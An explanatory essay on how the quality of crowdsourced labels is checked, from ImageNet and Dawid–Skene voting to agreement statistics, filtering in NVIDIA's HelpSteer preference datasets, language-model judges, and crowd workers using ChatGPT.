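# Measuring the quality of human preference labels for open-ended text

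## How image labels are crowdsourced, and how preference labels differ

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect these labels because much of what people want from a model, such as a good poem, has no correct answer that a program could check. The companies pay people, called annotators, to choose the better response in each pair, then train the model to produce more responses like the chosen ones. This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some annotators are professional staff at data companies, and others are crowd workers, who sign up through an open online platform and earn a small sum per task.

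A model trained on poor labels picks up their faults, so developers have good reason to check the labels. Researchers disagree about what makes a label good. Some look for agreement between annotators, some for the judgement of trained readers, and some treat disagreement as information to keep. The checking tools in common use predate this dispute. Statisticians and computer scientists designed them for tasks such as classifying patients or naming the object in a photograph, where most items have one right answer.

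### Building ImageNet

The best-known product of the older method is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was the main testbed for image recognition for over a decade. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes an early version with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into about 80,000 sets of synonyms and arranges the sets from general to specific.

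For each category, the team searched several image search engines for its synonyms. To get more results, they added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave an average of over 10,000 candidate images per category. Only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so most of the remaining work was discarding images.

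Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, filtered the candidate images. Each worker saw a batch of images with the definition of one category and a link to Wikipedia, and marked every image that contained an object of that category. Workers therefore answered a yes-or-no question about each image instead of choosing from thousands of category names. Several workers judged each image independently, and the team kept it only if a convincing majority said yes.

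Some categories needed more votes than others. Almost anyone can spot a cat, while six workers who looked for Burmese cats in the same few pictures contradicted one another. Deng and colleagues handled this by calibration. For each category they had at least ten workers vote on an initial sample of images, and from those votes they worked out how probable it was that an image belonged, given any running tally. They then collected votes on each remaining image until the probability passed a preset threshold. Part of their result for two categories looks like this:

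| Votes so far | Probability for "cat" | Probability for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 0 no | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes, 0 no | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes, 0 no | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0 yes, 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Two yes votes make it nearly certain that an image shows a cat, but even three leave a one in ten chance that an image does not show a Burmese cat. A separate group of people inspected the final images in a random sample of mammal and vehicle categories and judged 99.7% of the images to be correctly labeled.

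### Why a majority beats its members

The case for collecting several votes is simple arithmetic. Suppose five annotators answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability *p*, and their errors have nothing to do with one another. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are right, which happens with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

For annotators who are right 80% of the time, the three terms come to 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, or 94% in all. Five mediocre labels have produced one rather good one. The same sum for other levels of skill, and for panels of eleven, gives:

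| Each annotator is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 55% | 59% | 63% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |

Extra votes amplify whatever tendency the annotators already have. A majority vote adds little accuracy when each annotator is barely better than a coin flip, and it does worse than a single annotator when each is wrong more often than right. A layperson's accuracy falls below 50% when two species look alike and the more familiar name is the wrong one.

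Independent errors matter as much as skill. Suppose annotators are again right 80% of the time on average, but one image in eight is deceptive. Only 10% of people label the deceptive images correctly, while 90% label the others correctly. A majority of five is now right 87% of the time, down from 94%. Adding more votes cannot raise this above 87.5%, because most people get the deceptive images wrong.

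### Gold questions and the Dawid–Skene method

Voting relies on everyone trying, so requesters mix in gold questions, test items with known answers, to find the people who are not. For example, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected labels for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten everyday categories such as airplane, cat, dog and truck. They had 2,571 Mechanical Turk workers each sort 200 of the 10,000 test images. An obvious image appeared after every 20 trials, and the team dropped anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right. Only 14 people failed. The remaining data, called CIFAR-10H, comprise 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per image.

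A gold question needs an undisputed answer, because otherwise failing it proves nothing about the annotator. Gold questions can therefore detect only carelessness and gross misunderstanding. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), a later study of the most ambiguous CIFAR-10 images, never excluded a participant for low accuracy alone, both because measuring accuracy assumes the original labels are true and to preserve the variety in what people saw. The problem is worse for open-ended text, where undisputed answers are hard to find.

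A statistical method can do some of the same work without known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, where several clinicians may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true value. In their model, every item has a hidden true class and every annotator has a table of error rates. Each entry is the chance that the annotator gives label *l* when the true class is *k*. For example, the tables might show that one annotator often labels deer as horses and that another guesses on every item.

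The true labels and the error rates would each be easy to work out from the other, but neither is known at the start. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for one software version of the method, describes how it alternates between estimating the two. It starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote. It then uses the current error tables to compute the probability of each class for each item, recomputes the error tables from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

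Dawid–Skene improves on plain voting by giving more weight to better annotators. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, one annotator is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. The first says yes and the other two say no. The yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each no vote multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The final odds are 4 to 1, an 80% probability of yes, although the majority said no. In practice the improvement can be modest. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled much of ImageNet's validation set (the 50,000 images on which researchers score their programs) with five crowd workers per task. They chose Dawid–Skene over majority voting after comparing both with expert labels, and noted that voting "performs well but worse".

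The formula behind the method shows what it rests on. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the probability of all the labels *y* as

$$\Pr(y) = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true class is *k*, $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator *j* gave item *i*, and $\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$ is the chance of that label from that annotator if the true class is *k*. The sum over *k* takes for granted that each item has one true class; Pullin and colleagues add the proviso that the class must be "meaningful and well-defined". The product over *j* multiplies the annotators' probabilities together, which is legitimate only if, once the true class is fixed, one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. If most annotators share a mistake, the method will tend to credit them with accuracy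 and mark down whoever got it right.

### Agreement, corrected for chance

Often a requester wants a single number for how consistent the annotators were. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label, is the obvious one, and it flatters them whenever one label is common. Two people who answered "no" to everything without looking would agree perfectly. Kappa corrects for this:

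$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Two cases show how much the correction can matter. In each, two annotators label 100 images and agree on 90.

- They both say yes to 45 images and both say no to 45, and the other 10 split evenly (five yes/no, five no/yes). Each annotator says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.80.
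- They both say no to 90 images, and the other 10 again split evenly. Each annotator says yes only 5% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

The low score is fair if the goal was to find the "yes" images, because each annotator found five and they had none in common.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, missing labels, and graded scales on which confusing 1 with 5 should count as worse than confusing 1 with 2. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *AnimalFarm* (2026), an audit of AI-generated hateful images with anthropomorphic characters, shows the same gap as the worked example. Two annotators agreed on whether the content was hateful for 96.0% of the images, yet alpha was 0.562. These figures imply that about 95% of the labels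 fell in one class, and that when one annotator used the rarer label, the other did so only about 58% of the time. Most disagreements involved ambiguous cues such as a choice of colour, and the annotators rarely disagreed about explicit props such as a noose.

### From a choice between two texts to a score

Collecting a preference label is superficially similar to collecting an image label. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes how an annotator usually types or reads a prompt, sees two responses from the model, and marks which is better. The form often has a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and some early work used an eight-point scale with no tie, so annotators had to favor one response. For training, developers then commonly reduce the answer to a single bit, chosen or rejected, which discards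 the strength of the preference.

The buyer and the vendor of preference labels first negotiate long written instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, in which data arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The early weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those batches for poor quality than of later ones.

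Preference labels are also relative. An ImageNet label is true or false of one photograph, regardless of any others. A preference label means only that the chosen response is better than the other one in the pair, so both may be wrong or both excellent. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from such pairs if the labelling is good.

Code can check part of some requests. Lambert's example is a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence must start with the letter *g*. A few lines of code can check the letter, and developers can build preference pairs from such constraints without an annotator. The rest of the request can't be checked this way, and preferences, as Lambert puts it, "are what we reach for when there is no right answer". In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert compares two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks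 which is better. One keeps to tidy rhyming couplets, while the other rhymes loosely and plays on the goldfish's three-second memory. A parent choosing something to read aloud might well prefer the couplets, and a poetry editor the other poem.

A pile of such choices cannot train a language model directly. The step in between is a reward model, a second model that learns from preference labels to give any single response a score. The link between choices and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

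$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a 50% probability that an annotator prefers A, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Conversely, if 75 of 100 annotators prefer A, the formula puts A ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1 points.

Training the reward model means adjusting its scores so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the procedure penalises the model by

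$$-\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$$

which is small when the chosen response already leads comfortably and grows when it trails. After many thousands of pairs the reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high scores.

The formula is convenient, but it combines many factors into one score. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the design of the screen. The formula also treats all disagreement as chance variation around a gap in score. If 75 people firmly prefer one response and 25 firmly prefer the other, the gap is the same as if 100 people were each unsure and had a 75% chance of choosing the first.

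### Three assumptions, and how well images meet them

Majority votes, gold questions and the Dawid–Skene method all assume that an item has one right answer, and a gold question needs an answer that nobody disputes. Voting, as crowdsourcing platforms use it, also requires that an ordinary person can see the answer quickly, because annotators have to be right more often than not and are paid for only seconds per item. Both voting and Dawid–Skene also need errors to be independent. Kappa and alpha can measure consistency without any of these three assumptions, but all three are needed if a high score is taken as proof that the labels are correct.

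It would be easy to suppose that photographs satisfy these conditions and poems do not. The record for photographs is more mixed than that.

ImageNet gave each photograph a single label, though many photographs show more than one thing. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) gave annotators a short list of candidate labels for each of 10,000 validation images and asked them to pick one for every distinct object. More than a fifth of the images contained objects from at least two categories. In nearly a third of those, most annotators chose something other than the ImageNet label as the main object. For example, a photograph labelled "pickelhaube", the spiked Prussian helmet, may show mostly a military uniform. The category list adds to the problem by including both "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Beyer and colleagues found that about 29% of the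 images they relabelled either showed several objects or fell under synonymous labels.

The latest and most thorough audit so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), for which the team trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images deserved more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet category. Even these annotators needed a rule for which objects to count. The team first asked them to label every object, but the answers depended on how hard each person looked, because some objects covered a few dozen pixels and could be identified only from context. The team then changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. They had also expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but revised both the guidelines and the category definitions as new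 cases came up.

An ordinary person can usually see the right label for a CIFAR-10 image quickly. The dataset's annotators got through 200 images in about 15 minutes, or under five seconds each. Ordinary people can't do this for many of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include 24 breeds of terrier. Volkov and colleagues describe a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" that actually shows a sidewinder, a different species that non-experts can hardly tell apart from it. They identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Training annotators only partly solves this problem. On a set of difficult images where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with Volkov and colleagues' trained annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time.

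Error rates across datasets are consistent with this. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, then showed each one to five crowd workers and counted it as an error if fewer than three of them saw the given label in the image. They confirmed errors in 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test images. The figure was 5.85% for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but a hundred categories, and 5.83% for ImageNet. These are lower bounds, since the team checked only the labels the algorithm had flagged, which probably explains part of the gap between their ImageNet figure and the 12% from Volkov and colleagues. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels counted as errors, workers agreed on a single replacement for 1,428. The rest, about half, had no simple correction, because a majority saw both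 candidate labels or neither, or no majority formed.

**Independent errors** are the condition that image labels meet least well, partly because of the yes-or-no question that made ImageNet affordable. Workers who see one proposed name without knowing the alternatives tend to accept it. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated the question with several different names for each image, annotators accepted another name at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the images. Even when annotators saw only one object in an image, they sometimes accepted as many as ten names. They picked far fewer when they had to choose from the candidate names side by side. Many of ImageNet's labels therefore depend more on the original search query than on the votes, and more votes on the same question would have changed little.

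This also suggests the original 99.7% may be too high. The people who produced that figure were independent of the first group of workers, but if they too checked one name at a time, they would have made many of the same mistakes, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that the labels were correct. The figure is not exactly comparable with later audits, because the 2009 check covered only mammals and vehicles, while the audits cover the 1,000 categories of a later competition.

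Shared error is easier to see in CIFAR-10, because so many people labelled each image. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, report that annotators were unanimous on only 35.7% of the CIFAR-10H images. That figure alone is weak evidence of shared error, since 51 people who each slipped at random on 2% of images would be unanimous on 36% of them. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, report high consensus on most images and substantial disagreement on a minority.

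The pattern of the disagreements is better evidence. Random slips would scatter over all nine wrong labels, especially as the experimenters shuffled the label positions on the screen, but Battleday and colleagues found that people mostly confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which had 747 other workers label CIFAR-10 images, found that they favoured "automobile" over "truck" and "horse" over "deer", although the true categories are equal in size. A blurry deer that looks like a horse to one person also looks like a horse to the next, as with the deceptive image in the voting arithmetic. Volkov and colleagues conclude that majority voting reduces random errors but leaves systematic ones in place.

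Auditors could find all of these faults because they had evidence other than the votes. They could zoom in on an image, compare two categories side by side or write to the man who photographed the snake. The goldfish poems come with no such evidence, so the closest thing to a check on a preference label is comparing it with other annotators' choices.

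## The view that agreement between annotators measures quality

Many developers make that comparison the standard: a good preference label is one that a second careful annotator would also have given. The case for this is that a reward model, to score new responses, needs a pattern that carries over from one person's choices to the next person's. Suppose each annotator independently picks the more popular of two responses with probability *p*, and *p* is the same for every pair. Two annotators then agree with probability

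$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If each annotator independently picks the more popular response in a pair with probability *p*, then two annotators who agree on 82% of pairs have a *p* of 90%, and even a perfect reward model can predict the next annotator's choice only 90% of the time. At 62.5% agreement, the maximum accuracy falls to 75%. At 50%, the choices are no more predictable than coin flips, and collecting more of them tells a developer nothing about which response annotators generally prefer. An annotator whose choices others don't share may still have consistent tastes, but a model that gives each response a single score for everybody can't represent them.

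Low agreement is also useful because it often points to faults in the instructions. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate responses on five-point scales for *HelpSteer2*, a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. Kappa was initially 0.465 for helpfulness and only 0.169 for coherence. The guidelines had left some cases open, such as whether coherence covered earlier turns of the conversation and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. One annotator's ratings alone would not have exposed these gaps.

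Wang and colleagues trained the same language model as a reward model on HelpSteer2 and several other datasets, then tested each version on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is agreed to be better. The version trained on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs, picked the better response 88.8% of the time, compared with 79.1% for Open Assistant, 73.9% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 66.1% for NVIDIA's own earlier dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), which had one annotator per response. These results only loosely support the agreement view, because HelpSteer2 also contained responses from stronger models. RewardBench is also flawed. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the right and wrong answers to its maths questions differ in formatting, which a reward model could exploit.

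### Settling hard cases in advance

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues argue that a project should decide at the start whether it wants its annotators to agree. In what they call the prescriptive approach, the designers write one view of the right answer into guidelines, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. In the descriptive approach, annotators report their own beliefs, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. A social media company that enforces one content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how views of hate speech vary needs descriptive ones. Projects that never choose end up with labels that neither apply one view consistently nor show the range of views.

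Under the prescriptive approach, disagreement is "a call to action" because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work, so agreement is a reasonable but noisy measure of quality. Under the descriptive approach, a low kappa shows at most that the task is subjective.

Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition. Kappa was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group, so the short definition did not improve agreement. Because the posts were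 the same and the annotators were assigned at random, the detailed guidelines almost certainly caused the higher agreement in the prescriptive group.

Guidelines can also produce agreement about the wrong thing. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of researchers who classified television shows by type of violence and worked hard to reach high agreement. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Annotators given a rule that strict rhyme beats loose rhyme would agree just as reliably about the two goldfish poems, and the poetry editor would still object. Röttger and colleagues would reply that the editor could at least read the rule and challenge it. They concede that no guidelines cover every case and that somebody has to decide whose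 view goes into them.

### Pooled amateurs against single experts

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) reported an early success for pooled labels in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. They collected ten labels per item from Mechanical Turk workers on five language tasks that already had expert labels. Workers rated the emotions in news headlines, rated how similar two words were, judged whether one sentence followed from another, put two events in order, and picked the right sense of the word "president". The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

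For the headlines, the team correlated each person's ratings with those of a panel of experts (1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means no relation). Averaged over six emotions, a single expert scored 0.576 and a single worker 0.417, but the average of four workers scored 0.589. For fear, though, even ten workers fell just short of one expert. On one sentence containing "president", the workers voted nine to one against the expert label. The workers were right, because the experts had labelled the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

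The result on headlines suggests that pooling can work on mild matters of opinion, since there is no fact about how much joy a headline contains. But the expert standard was sometimes low. On anger, an expert's correlation with the other experts was only 0.459, and pooling two workers was enough to exceed it. Snow and colleagues also used only multiple-choice answers and numbers within a fixed range, and none of their tasks involved judging which of two texts was better written.

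### A modern protocol, step by step

Current projects add many safeguards to simple pooling, and NVIDIA has published its methods in unusual detail.

The first step is to screen annotators. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of 40,476 comparisons, NVIDIA's vendors recruited over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science answers, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge answers in other languages.

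The next step is to train the annotators. Annotators for the original *HelpSteer* took a course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Kraus and Kroll also recommend practice rounds, with a researcher available to answer questions, and a small pilot study. The team can then calibrate the task by checking whether each disagreement in the pilot came from the design, the guidelines or a real difference of opinion.

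In the main round of HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people independently judged each pair of responses. They chose from six options, scored from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better") with no zero, or declared that neither response was valid. They gave a reason in one or two sentences, and could search the web but not consult a language model. HelpSteer2 started with three annotators per response and added two if their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. At least two people then reviewed each HelpSteer2 annotation, and the vendor removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest.

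The next step removes outliers. NVIDIA keeps the three votes closest to one another and averages them. If four people vote −3, 2, 2 and 3, NVIDIA discards the −3 and the pair enters the dataset as a 2, with no record that one person thought Response 1 much better. If the closest three votes span more than two points, NVIDIA discards the whole pair. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which adds direct comparisons to the HelpSteer2 ratings, gives the example of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where the closest three votes are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points.

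Some projects adjudicate disputes instead. Kraus and Kroll describe teams that have annotators discuss each disputed item, or hand it to one more annotator whose decision is final. This keeps the item, but the final label may reflect only one person's view.

### What discarding disputed items does to the score

HelpSteer3-Preference reports a kappa of 0.890, which its team credits to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering of outliers and disputed pairs. These are different kinds of cause. Recruitment and training change how people judge, while filtering only changes which judgements remain. The published figures allow a partial separation:

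| Change | Kappa before | Kappa after | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues: detailed guidelines instead of a short definition | 0.15 | 0.78 | How people judged |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness: clearer guidelines, more reviews, removal of outlying votes and annotators | 0.465 | 0.706 | Both |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness: removal of about 10% of samples | 0.706 | 0.791 | Which judgements remained |
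| HelpSteer2-Preference: closest three votes kept, 10% of tasks removed | 0.489 | 0.843 | Which judgements remained |
| HelpSteer2-Preference: pairs with an average near zero also removed | 0.843 | 0.878 | Which judgements remained |

(NVIDIA's kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so its values are not comparable with those of Röttger and colleagues.)

In HelpSteer2-Preference, filtering raised kappa from a level that Wang and colleagues call moderate to one they call strong, although the judgments themselves did not improve. Filtering can produce perfect agreement even from random votes. If five annotators choose between two responses by flipping coins, at least three will always match, so a team that keeps the closest three votes will report a kappa of 1 without losing any pairs. Only the number of discarded votes would reveal that the votes were random. A kappa calculated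 after filtering therefore means little without the discard rate, which for HelpSteer2 was about half of all annotations.

Wang and colleagues filtered the data because they sensibly did not want to train a reward model on pairs whose better response they could not confidently identify, and some of the discarded votes must have been careless. But they explain that a large spread of votes suggests either that a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. The filter removes the pair in both cases, though only the second involves a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restored the discarded HelpSteer2 annotations and reported a kappa of 0.389. It traced most of the disagreements to taste or unclear prompts instead of error. The high published scores therefore measure agreement on the pairs that were kept, and don't show how often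 two users would agree about a new poem from a model.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a test set for reward models that attaches a written criterion to every comparison. Three of its authors, all doctoral students in computer science, wrote the criteria and then judged each pair by them. One criterion, for a question about finding a neighbour's wifi password, was that the response should strongly discourage unethical behaviour. The team removed 38% of the samples, 23% because the criterion was too vague or too specific and 15% because the three students could not reach a consensus, even with similar training and a written criterion for each judgement. The team reports an alpha of 0.701 but does not say whether it calculated this before or after those removals. Most of the material was not text, however, and only 417 of the 3,725 remaining pairs compare written answers to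 written prompts.

### When the annotators are machines

Language models can also compare responses, and they are a good test of the agreement view because they agree with each other so often. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students and six language models judge the same 300 pairs of responses for *TaP*, a method of generating preference data in Chinese. On average, two students agreed on 78% of pairs, a student and a model on 83%, and two models on 93%. If agreement measured quality, the models would be better annotators than the students, and the best student would be the one whose choices most resembled the models'.

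Defenders can accept that conclusion and argue that people and models respond to the same qualities in a text, but models do so more consistently. The figures fit this fairly well. Suppose each pair has one response that people generally prefer, that students pick it 88% of the time and models 96%, and that their mistakes are independent. Ignoring ties, these assumptions reproduce the agreement seen within each group and predict that a student and a model will agree 85% of the time, close to the actual 83%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' choices reliably reflect human preferences. *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on magistrate-level legal work, similarly takes agreement among its four machine judges as a sign of "genuine quality differences". The judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order (0.984 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings).

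Critics answer that this confuses reliability, how far repeated measurements give the same result, with validity, how far they capture what they are meant to. The *TaP* figures could look the same if students and models both favoured longer responses. Agreement on rankings is even weaker evidence, because a bias shared by all the judges would also give them the same ranking. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three machine judges with three human annotators on legal reasoning about human rights cases. The machine judges ranked the three experimental settings identically on every criterion and agreed with one another far more than the humans did, yet their scores followed a pattern of their own instead of the human consensus. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that machine judges from different companies agreed with one another more than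 with the reference labels and tended to make the same mistakes. Their votes therefore fail the condition of independent errors, as the ImageNet workers' votes did.

Part of the gap in *TaP* may also come from the procedure. The models scored each response twice on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, with the order of the responses swapped the second time, and their scores were averaged. The students only marked A, B or a tie. In the hate-speech experiment, detailed instructions alone raised raw agreement among people from 72.5% to 93.7%, a bigger difference than the gap between the students and the models. The students might well have matched the models' consistency if they had followed the same procedure.

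Anyone who still prefers the students' labels needs a reason other than agreement. The obvious reason is that preference labels are supposed to record what people like, which is equally a reason to keep the disputed pairs that NVIDIA's filters remove.

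## The view that judging good writing takes skill a crowd check cannot see

Another possible reason is that some people judge writing better than others, and the usual checks cannot identify the better judges. Edwin Chen, the founder and head of the data company Surge AI, made this case in the December 2025 Lenny's Podcast episode *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*. Chen gives the example of a request for an eight-line poem about the moon. A careless buyer of data accepts any response that is a poem, has eight lines and contains the word "moon". Such a poem can still be dull, so Chen also asks whether it has subtle imagery, surprises the reader and teaches "something about the nature of moonlight".

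One of Chen's own examples of a good response is a haiku about moonlight on water. A haiku normally has three lines, so it would fail the eight-line check. Chen probably didn't intend the conflict, but annotators often have to choose between a lovely poem that ignores part of the request and a competent one that follows it.

### Removing the worst and finding the best

Chen compares Surge's work to Google Search, which has to remove spam and pages that don't load, then find the best page among the rest. Gold questions and agreement scores mostly do the first job, and nobody designed them to find the few people who judge poetry well.

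A made-up example shows how much the second job can matter. Suppose one poem in every pair is better, and a project has 100 annotators. Ten guess at random, 80 are ordinary readers who pick the better poem 60% of the time, and ten are skilled readers who pick it 85% of the time. On average, they are right 61.5% of the time. Removing all ten guessers raises the average to only 62.8%, while keeping only the skilled readers raises it to 85%.

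Pooling ordinary readers' judgments improves accuracy slowly. A majority of five is right 68% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and it takes about 25 ordinary readers to match one skilled reader. These figures assume that readers make independent errors, but ordinary readers may all be too fond of tidy rhymes. It would also be hard to identify the skilled readers from agreement scores, because in this example an ordinary reader agrees with a skilled reader on 57% of pairs, with another ordinary reader on 52%, and with a guesser on 50%.

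Chen says Surge instead collects thousands of signals about each person. The company records keystrokes and how quickly people answer, has others review the work, and trains models on what each person produces to see whether the models improve. It also tracks whether someone is good at poetry, essays or technical documentation, and uses all this to assign people to projects. Much of Chen's description concerns people who write material for models, and a good writer may not be a good judge of writing, which is what preference labels require.

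Chen also has a commercial interest in this view. According to Lenny's Newsletter, in *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*, Surge passed $1 billion in annual revenue with under 100 employees, and the podcast's host "may be an investor in the companies discussed". Surge has not published its method, so nobody outside the company can check how well the signals identify good judges of poetry, and the argument needs other evidence.

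### Gold questions and consensus scores

A gold question about poetry needs two poems where nobody would dispute which is better. In practice, that means pairing a decent poem with a broken one. Passing shows that an annotator noticed the broken poem, but it doesn't help much in predicting how well they will choose between two decent ones.

Hidden test questions can still show that a batch of labels is worthless. *COMPASS* (2022), a paper about a support tool for novelists, describes a 2019 experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which crowd workers evaluated text that filled gaps in stories. One question in 11 was a hidden test, and the workers performed close to random guessing on these tests. A high score would have been much less informative because it would only have ruled out guessing.

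Consensus scoring grades annotators by how often they match the majority, so it doesn't require known correct answers. It fails when most annotators make the same mistake. In a blog post on agreement scores, Surge AI illustrates this with a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are yes, no, and "cannot be determined".

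Surge says that 80% of people choose "cannot be determined", because they aren't told whether Anne is married. The correct answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

With so few people right, a majority vote will almost always be wrong, and a platform that scores by consensus will mark down those who solved the puzzle. Paying for agreement makes this worse by changing what annotators try to do. If a platform pays a bonus whenever an annotator matches a randomly chosen colleague, someone who has solved the puzzle and knows that most people get it wrong will earn the bonus 20% of the time with the right answer and 80% of the time with the wrong one. Under the same bonus, an annotator comparing the two goldfish poems does best by guessing which one most people will like. The labels then record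 what annotators believe about average taste, and agreement rises as they get better at guessing. Surge adds that annotators who share an office can coordinate their answers.

Surge accepts that agreement is a useful check on simple questions with objective answers, such as whether a comment contains a word from a list of profanities. Its puzzle is also an easier case than a poem, because whoever solves it can give a two-sentence proof that anyone who follows it must accept. A poetry editor outvoted by four other annotators can offer reasons but no proof. The puzzle therefore shows that a majority can be wrong, but not that the editor is right.

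### Attention checks and workers who use language models

Requesters also use attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular option, to confirm that a person is reading the questions. These checks work only if passing them requires a person who is paying attention.

That assumption began to fail soon after chatbots became popular. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to condense medical research abstracts into about 100 words. They received 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers. To find out who had used a language model, they trained a detector on 128 human summaries from before ChatGPT and 320 they generated with ChatGPT. The detector classified 99% of held-out summaries correctly.

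The detector flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely synthetic than not, and 15 (33%) at a stricter threshold of 98% probability. Keystroke records supported the result. The detector classed all five summaries that involved no pasting as human. At the stricter threshold, it flagged 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract.

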